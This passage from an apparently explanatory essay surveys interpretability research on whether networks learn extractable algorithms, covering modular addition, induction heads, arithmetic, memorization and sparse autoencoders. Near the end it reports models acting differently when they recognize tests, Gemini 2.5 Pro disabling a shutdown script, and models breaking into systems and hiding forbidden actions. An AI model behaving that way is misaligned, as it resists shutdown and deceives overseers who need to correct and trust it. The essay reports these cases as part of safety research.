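Later researchers have looked for a single description that covers all the variants. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, an ancient result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number that meets both conditions.

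On this account, each circle in the network provides an approximate clue of the same kind. A unit tuned to one frequency responds to a group of answers that lie close together on that circle. Units tuned to other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all of them. The clues don't have to be exact remainders, so the method also works when the modulus is a prime number such as 59 or 113.

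McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found the same growth in trained transformers and in simpler networks without attention. In networks with up to four layers, they could replace the units with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders, as one would expect if they were using something like the theorem.

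McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether such a pair counts as one algorithm or two depends on which details belong to the algorithm and which to its implementation. So anyone counting the undiscovered algorithms in a network first has to decide how detailed a description of an algorithm should be.

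Researchers also disagree about whether networks use the clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of a clock and the other of a pizza. In both, the inputs to the first layer of units after attention formed the same filled disc, the pattern that averaging produces. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their networks used a modulus of 59, as Zhong's did, so they did not directly retest Nanda's.

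If McCracken and colleagues are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles, the frequencies and the scoring but were wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. Their explanation would then have contained a mistake despite passing unusually strict tests. McCracken and colleagues also list other open questions. For example, nobody knows why some networks with a single hidden layer use every possible frequency, but use only a few if they can also learn where to place the numbers or have a second hidden layer.

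The method also does not extend to every similar task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on Nanda's analysis to study how networks combine other mathematical objects, such as rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later study refuted its general account by training networks under the same conditions and finding that they sorted the rearrangements into groups instead.

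### Copying what came next

A network trained on modular addition can do only that task, whereas language models can learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the GPT-3 ability that changed Gwern's mind. The model's predictions improve as it reads more of the text, even though its weights stay fixed.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic traced part of this ability to a simple mechanism. It consists of two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose that a story introduces a character called Vessa Tarn and, some pages later, the model has just read "Vessa" again. If each name is a single token, the mechanism works like this:

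1. A head in an early layer copies to every position the identity of the token before it. The position of "Tarn" now also holds the information that "Vessa" came just before.
2. At the second "Vessa", a head in a later layer searches for earlier positions that hold this information. It finds "Tarn".
3. The later head copies "Tarn" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token.

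The later head is called an induction head. It also works on sequences of random tokens that the model has never seen, so it can't be a store of common word pairs. Induction heads need a model with at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues had earlier found them in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

Programmers have long used this idea in file-compression software, which shortens files by finding an earlier copy of the current text and pointing back to it. Networks learned it in training, without anyone programming it in, and use it to predict language.

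Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. A looser version of these heads could match tokens that are similar but not identical, so a model might complete a translation by following the pattern of earlier ones. The researchers studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too.

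In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and in-context learning appeared together, and something else could have caused both. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to bigger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But a model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance without its induction heads, so it must have had another way to do part of the task. The sequences were also much simpler than ordinary text.

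Researchers have a partial theory of why training finds induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a very small version of the task. They proved that training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these explained the appearance of an induction head. The training time before the head appeared grew with the square of the input length. Results like this could eventually let researchers predict which algorithms training will find, but so far they cover only one very simple mechanism.

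### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

A model can't copy an answer that isn't in its prompt. If the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and then asks what goes with 4, the model has to work out the rule from the examples to get 12.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) trained transformers on this kind of problem, called linear regression. The transformers' predictions closely matched those of one of several standard methods, depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data. These methods included gradient descent, exact least squares (which finds the best-fitting line directly), and ridge regression (which also keeps the slope small to guard against noise). But different methods can give similar predictions, so the match alone does not identify the algorithm.

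von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, compared the weights as well. They first showed that a single attention layer can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does. In the example above, gradient descent might start with a slope of 0. With a step size of 0.2, and a loss equal to half the average squared error, one step raises the slope to 1.5, so the prediction for 4 is 6.

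An attention layer can reach the same prediction without ever storing a slope. It multiplies each example's input by the new input and uses the result to weight that example's output:

3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4) = 60

Multiplying by 0.1, which is the step size divided by the number of examples, gives 6. The layer also subtracts from each example the part that a slope of 1.5 already explains. This leaves 1.5 of the 3 and 3 of the 6. A second layer can repeat the calculation with these remainders:

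1.5 × (1 × 4) + 3 × (2 × 4) = 30

This adds another 3 and brings the prediction to 9, as a second step of gradient descent would. Each further layer can take one more step towards 12.

The researchers then trained attention layers on random problems in which each input was a list of ten numbers. The weights of a trained single layer nearly matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on larger inputs than those used in training, including inputs large enough that gradient descent itself starts to fail.

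Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) also finds that transformers can approach the answer faster than plain gradient descent. The name GD++ was new, but correcting for uneven steepness is a standard idea in mathematics.

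Training found a learning algorithm in these experiments, which bears on Byrnes's view that automated search is badly suited to finding them. However, the algorithm was close to methods that people had already designed, and the training data consisted entirely of the problems it solves. The models were also very small, with at most a few layers. Most used a simplified form of attention, and models with standard attention matched gradient descent less closely.

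### Do large language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that these results carry over to language models. Language models train on ordinary text, so a transformer trained only on millions of regression problems shows what the design can do but not what a language model does. The weights that von Oswald's team worked out by hand also contain far more zeros than real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of some blocks of weights would have to be zero, and the actual proportion of near-zero weights is much lower.

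Shen and colleagues also point out that ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Reordering the same eight examples changed LLaMA-7B's predictions, which rules out an exact match with that form of gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against approximate versions, or against versions that process examples one at a time and so depend on their order. But in-context learning and gradient descent also differed in other comparisons on LLaMA-7B, such as how they changed the model's predicted words. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

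*From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other large language models are capable at regression when given examples of numerical relationships in the prompt, but it says that whether they use gradient descent is debated. The fourth premise fits this case well, because the models have the ability and nobody has established which method produces it. The method could be gradient descent, something close to copying from the nearest example, a mixture of several methods, or one that people don't know.

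The training data probably affects which of these a model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent overview of deep learning theory, treats in-context learning as an algorithm but emphasizes that it depends on the model's training data. For example, ridge regression is the best possible method if the slopes and the noise follow bell curves, so training on such problems favors it. Ordinary text contains far more varied patterns, and a model trained on it may not learn any single named method.

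### Extracting methods automatically

Recovering these algorithms took a lot of manual work, even for very small networks. Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to automate it in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which keep a running memory as LSTMs do, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software then simplified each network, translated its memory into whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that update those values the way the network does. If it succeeded, it wrote the result as a Python program.

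The software produced a correct program for 32 of the tasks. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4 to write programs for the same tasks. It solved 30, but failed 13 of the 32 that the software solved. The software doesn't learn from code that people have written, so it could in principle extract a method that no programmer has used. These tasks gave it little chance to do so, because people already knew good ways to solve them. The same is true of modular addition and line fitting. Researchers pick such tasks because they can recognize the answer, which makes the explanations easier to check but discoveries less likely.

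In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark searched directly for unfamiliar methods. They used a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, to generate many small networks for the single task of adding up the absolute values of 16 numbers. A setting controlled how strongly the hypernetwork favoured simple networks over accurate ones. Each generated network had 48 units between its inputs and its output, and 816 connections.

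The researchers found three methods, only one of which they had expected. The expected method uses one unit for the positive part of each number and another for the negative part. For −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, which add up to the absolute value, 3. The researchers named the other two the convexity algorithm and the pudding algorithm, and both made sense to them once they had seen them. The pudding algorithm relies on a formula that becomes exact only as one of its constants grows without limit. The trained hypernetwork could also produce correct networks for lists of lengths it had not been trained on.

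Along with the pizza method, these two methods are the best evidence here that networks can arrive at workable methods that people would not have thought of. The researchers did not expect them, but they may not be new to mathematics, and a programmer can add up absolute values in one line. The hypernetwork was also built to generate networks that people can understand. Conventional training on the same task produces networks that get the right answers but have weights that look like noise.

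## Evidence that networks rely on stored answers and rules of thumb

Each of those small networks was trained on one task. A language model learns to add alongside many other abilities, mostly from text that nobody wrote to teach arithmetic, and its method may be less tidy. The main rival to the third premise is that larger models may do better because they store more facts and more rules that are each useful in only a few situations, none of which is an algorithm that anyone would want to extract.

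Ordinary addition is a good test case because three research teams have studied how language models do it and described it in very different terms. All three looked at answers that the model gives without writing out any working.

### Thousands of small votes

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with roughly 6 to 70 billion weights, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number was small enough to fit in a single token. They found the parts of the network that affect the answer by copying internal values from one prompt into another. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a few attention heads carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and units in the second half of the network compute the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of them, are enough to do this.

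Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. If the correct answer is 158, a few more rules of this kind, such as "the answer ends in 8" and "the answer is below 165", would rule out the others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm and with a store of memorized sums.

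To test this, they switched off all the units that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. This partial loss is consistent with many rules supporting each answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen for the particular sum, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The rules had also accumulated gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

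The labels are fairly loose, though. The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a unit as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule predicted. By that standard, 91% of the important units followed a rule. But the rules did not explain the model's mistakes very well. The researchers had expected too few rules to apply to the sums the model got wrong, but found that slightly more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right. On the sums it got wrong, the units together gave the correct answer a little less support.

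### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, Pythia and GPT-J, along with Llama 3.1, and concluded that they do use an algorithm. In these models, a number from 0 to 99 corresponds to a position on each of four circles and on a line. The positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with the line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the helix that repeats every 10 numbers, numbers that differ by 10 lie directly above one another.

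Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help prevent errors from noise, as the extra circles do in modular addition.

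To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its internal values for a number with values computed from the helix alone, which needs only nine quantities. This was 86% as effective at restoring the right answer as copying the original values in full. Using a polynomial in the number, also with nine quantities, was only 37% as effective.

The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers that take in the positions of 36 and 59 and the layers that hold the position of 95, but they could not isolate the calculation that produces the third position from the first two. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. In Llama 3.1, which was the most accurate of the three models and got 98% of two-digit sums right, the helix for the answer had less effect than in the others.

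### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate it using 30 million components called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize. They then followed the features that influenced the answer to 36 + 59, and found two paths running side by side:

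1. The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The second path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for that combination, which then activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results come together. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

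The estimate is off by three, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. An estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85 than to 95, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

The second path includes a small lookup table of memorized single-digit sums. Nothing in either path corresponds to carrying the 1. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while its method of adding develops separately.

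The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A model that only stored complete sums would have no separate step for adding final digits that it could reuse here.

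Other interventions had less clear results. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were now adding 9 and 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 changed it to 91, although adding 6 and 6 should have given an answer ending in 2. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Can all three be right?

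The three descriptions overlap a good deal. A unit that supports even answers responds to a position on the circle that repeats every 2, and one that supports answers ending in 5 responds to a position on the circle that repeats every 10. A rule about the range from 150 to 180 estimates size, like the line in the helix or the first path in Claude. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but some of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* finds rules by starting from single units, while the helix study finds circles because it starts from the way the model represents numbers.

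In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how the rules and the circles can fit together. They found that much of Llama 3.1's ability to add depends on 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the units of that kind in the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others only reduced it to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, and the units in each group respond to patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each unit follows a rule, responding only to certain combinations of inputs, but the outputs of a group add up to the right position on its circle.

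Some disagreements remain. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules with no single procedure behind it, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of steps with one central operation, which nobody has yet isolated. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia, so the disagreement can't come from using different models. Claude also has features for sums that start with a particular digit, such as 9, and these features don't fit neatly on any of the circles.

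This way of adding meets some of the tests for an algorithm. The model reuses the same steps for many sums, and researchers can often predict what happens when they alter a step. The method is probably best described as an approximate algorithm made from small lookup tables and estimates. That is closer to a real algorithm than the rival explanation allows for addition, but far less exact than the method taught in school.

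### How much a network can store

Other researchers have measured how much a network can memorize. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, whose details were chosen at random so that no rule could predict them. Each birth date had 67,200 possible values, so storing it takes about 16 bits. Storing all of a person's details except the name takes about 48 bits. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, so one person's details took up about 24 weights. They stored about 1 bit per weight when trained on each fact only 100 times.

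Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead and found that models memorized about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. But the result depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in a test with random labels.

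Morris and colleagues mention a recent language model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the main estimates imply:

| Bits per weight | Total storage | Training tokens per stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 gigabyte | 1,875 |
| 2 | 2 gigabytes | 938 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 521 |

Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, the model could store at most about 0.2% of the total, so it can't have memorized most of its training text. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorized it until they reached their storage capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. This roughly matches the prediction from Gwern's argument about arithmetic.

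But a model without room for all its training text can still have plenty of room for the answers to a particular task. About 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers, including zero, add up to 1,000 or less. Storing each answer takes about 10 bits, so at 2 bits per weight the whole table would fit in 2.5 million weights, or 0.03% of the model. Researchers had to look inside the models to find out that they weren't using such a table.

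The same measurements also support the rival explanation, that a model ten times larger can do better on many questions just by knowing more. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. A larger model could store many more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights.

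### Separating recall from reasoning

If recall and reasoning relied on different weights, researchers might be able to remove one and keep the other. Jack Merullo and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They looked at how sharply the average loss over a lot of text rises when the weights move in a particular direction. It rises steeply if many kinds of text depend on that direction, but hardly changes if only one memorized passage does. They then removed the parts of the weights that had little effect on this average.

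This edit greatly reduced the models' ability to recite text from memory. For example, given a prompt that breaks off after "a window into the history of yo", the original model continued with an advertising line, "With historical records, you do", while the edited model wrote "What if you could know when and". Logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text mostly survived, but arithmetic and recalling facts without a supplied text got worse.

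The damage to arithmetic suggests that arithmetic has more in common with recall than with reasoning, which fits the rival explanation. However, arithmetic could rely on specialized weights without relying on stored answers. The method finds weights that few texts depend on, which would include those of a compact algorithm for a rare task. Most text contains no sums, so the 28 units in Llama 3.1 might matter little on average even though they carry out a general procedure.

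ESM-2 is a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers can use it to predict which parts of a protein touch when the chain folds, even though nobody trained it directly on protein structures, so it looks as if it might have learned some new science. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhidian Zhang, Sergey Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested how much of the chain the model needs for this prediction. They hid parts of the sequence in different ways and found that short stretches around the two touching parts were the most useful for recovering the prediction.

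ESM-2 appears to recognize pairs of short patterns, or motifs, that have evolved together, and to have stored statistics about which pairs touch. Short stretches of the protein chain are enough for its predictions, which should not be the case if it worked out how the whole chain folds. These statistics are useful but are not a new theory of folding, and simpler statistical models use the same kind of information. The research began with a related failure, in which structure predictors based on protein language models gave physically implausible shapes for variants of known proteins.

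### Many skills in order of usefulness

Networks learn facts and narrow rules one at a time, but the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In their account, a network's abilities consist of many separate skills, called quanta. The network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first.

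Suppose that half of all predictions need the first skill, a sixth need the second, a twelfth need the third, and in general a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) need skill number k. If the network has learned the first n skills, the share of predictions that need a skill it lacks is

1/(n + 1)

After 9 skills the remaining error is a tenth, after 99 a hundredth, and after 999 a thousandth. The network learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills that the total error falls smoothly. More generally, if skill k is needed in proportion to 1/k^(α + 1), the error remaining after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With an α of 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many skills.

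Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial data set made up of many small tasks. The network learned each task fairly suddenly, while its overall loss fell smoothly. They also searched for skills in small language models by grouping predictions that would push the weights in similar directions during training. In one group, the predictions continued a numbered sequence, and in another, they started a new line in text with a fixed width.

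The formula depends only on how often a skill is needed, so it applies equally to a method for adding numbers, a rule about commas or the name of a capital city. If how often each fact is needed falls off in the right way from the most common fact to the rarest, a network that only stores facts will improve along the same curve as one that learns algorithms. Smooth improvement with scale is therefore not evidence that networks do one rather than the other.

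The order in which networks learn skills somewhat favours the rival explanation. A general method is useful in many situations, so even a small network should learn it early, and scaling up will mostly add skills that are rarely needed. But this assumes that skills take up equal room and don't depend on one another. If a method has many parts that only help once they are all in place, a network might learn it late even if it is useful. In the modular addition network, the trigonometric method formed over thousands of passes through the data before accuracy on new sums improved much.

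### Organized rules on unfamiliar problems

Someone who accepts the third premise can reply that a large set of heuristics is an achievement if it is well organized. Long multiplication, for example, also relies on a times table. In Llama 3.1, many imprecise units combine to give the right answer to nearly every two-digit sum. If this organization is a real method, it should also work on problems unlike the ones the model learned from.

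Llama 3.1 reuses its method for ordinary addition on other subjects. Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computed 6 + 8 = 14 with the same units it uses for ordinary sums, and later layers converted 14 to February, though it could have used a circle of twelve months instead. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, it got 82% of the questions about months right, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Many of its mistakes came after the addition. On questions it got wrong, copying the values across revealed the correct total (for example, 30 for the month twenty months after October) in 63% of cases.

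In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Newer models may well do better.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In the first, the model added the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. GPT-5, which processes digits in groups of three, made fewer errors when the number of digits was a multiple of three. In the second, the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry a 1 from a column that added up to 10.

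The carrying errors seemed to occur independently of one another. In random sums, the digits in about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model makes a carrying error in 1% of these columns, it will avoid such errors in about 96% of 20-digit sums but only 83% of 100-digit sums.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for such errors from inside a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to know what to carry before it has written the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The exact amount that these columns pass to the hundreds is

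14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of the unrounded carry and then rounds it down. If the true amount is near 1.51, a little noise still leaves a carry of 1, but if it is 0.99, the same noise can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. When the model added three ten-digit numbers, its errors clustered near such boundaries.

These results count against the idea that the model only looks up stored answers. There are nearly 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, too many to store, so a model that gets many of these sums right can't be looking them up. But its method is less reliable than the one children learn, which works for numbers of any length if each step is done correctly.

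Models can also add column by column, as children do, if they write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines written solutions to four- and six-digit sums that work through the columns, with steps such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". In Bie's tests, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better than the others on long numbers because it usually wrote a short Python script to add them.

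## How much of large models remains unexplained

When a model writes out its working or a Python script, anyone can read at least part of its method, but nobody can simply read the calculation inside the network before each token. The fourth premise is that nobody has identified the algorithms in that calculation, and people who build the models say much the same. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability researchers publish their work, introduces language models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

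Statements like these can mean that nobody has looked at how a model does something, that researchers have looked and failed to work it out, or that they can explain the parts but not how the parts combine. The fourth premise is true in all three cases, but the cases are not equally good evidence that the missing explanation involves an unknown algorithm.

### Not examined, not understood, not put together

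Most abilities of large models are probably unexplained because nobody has examined them. Researchers have traced how a few models add numbers, count months or recall certain facts, which is a tiny part of what those models can do. Outsiders can't study the internals of the most capable commercial models because the companies keep the weights private.

The best example of researchers trying and failing to fully explain a network comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The largest one the group more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest one it studied closely has 432 weights, and the group does not fully understand it. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights as that 432-weight network.

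The 432-weight network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. A program can do this in a few lines by keeping track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The group failed to explain the network even though people already know an exact method for its task. The network may have learned only a messy approximation.

Hilton's standard is also unusually strict. An explanation has to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting the right answers. Someone who ignored the weights would guess 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. A full explanation has to make the true accuracy unsurprising without relying on calculations whose own results are surprising. Hilton would call it a major breakthrough if an estimate of this kind for the 432-weight network were even as precise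 as testing on random examples with the same amount of compute.

Addition in language models is closer to the third situation. Researchers can describe many of the units involved, but they have not isolated the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, and they still disagree about whether the units together carry out an algorithm.

### Why one neuron can seem to do unrelated jobs

Many neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers, respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to explain a network by finding out what activates each neuron.

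The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own pattern of activity across several neurons, so every neuron is part of several patterns. On this account, concepts share neurons because they rarely interfere with each other, so they don't have to be related.

An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this works. Suppose the pattern for a cat is (1, 0), for a car (−0.5, 0.87), and for a violin (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with 0.

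| Image shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Violin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores are perfect when only one concept is present. When a cat and a car appear together, they interfere and each gets only half its proper score, so the arrangement works best for concepts that rarely appear together. Anyone who studied only the first neuron would see it react to cats, cars and violins and find no common theme.

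A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It describes the activity of one layer as a sum of patterns, called features, and usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training pushes it to rebuild the activity accurately from this description while using few features at a time.

In the example, the autoencoder would receive only the values of the two neurons. The values (1, 0) could come from one part cat, or from two parts cat, one part car and one part violin. The autoencoder would give the first description because that one uses fewer concepts. It would describe (0.5, 0.87) as one part cat and one part car, which recovers both concepts at full strength.

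Autoencoders make imperfect copies of a model's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the resulting loss in performance by replacing one layer's activity with the best available copy. The language model then usually predicted text no better than a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The estimate relies on extending scaling curves, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in a reply, called hard to get right. If the estimate is roughly correct, the copy loses about as much performance as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute had added, so the algorithms that scaling produced may be in the part the autoencoder leaves out.

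### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that even a nearly complete account still felt "far out of reach". Nanda had direct experience of such work, having led the study that recovered the trigonometric method for modular addition.

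The team's main criticism of its own work was that it had measured progress badly. It had made autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations more accurately for a given number of features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction needed to be before it helped explain the model. Practical tests gave mixed results. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people it can recall facts about from people it can't.

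Simpler methods often worked better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and confirmed the guess by changing the prompt. Neither investigation required knowing what algorithm the model was running.

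Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult, but Lindsey mostly emphasizes new needs. Models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less and less.

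One of the tools that encouraged the change translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of a pattern of activity, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. These descriptions identify information present at some point in the network, but they don't list the steps that produced it. The fourth premise is that such a list is missing.

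Both teams changed course partly because other work seemed more urgent, which makes their decisions weaker evidence that full explanation is impossible. The DeepMind researchers say they can't rule out success with more time. But if fewer people look for complete explanations, more abilities will stay unexplained because nobody has examined them.

### The case that networks are already clean

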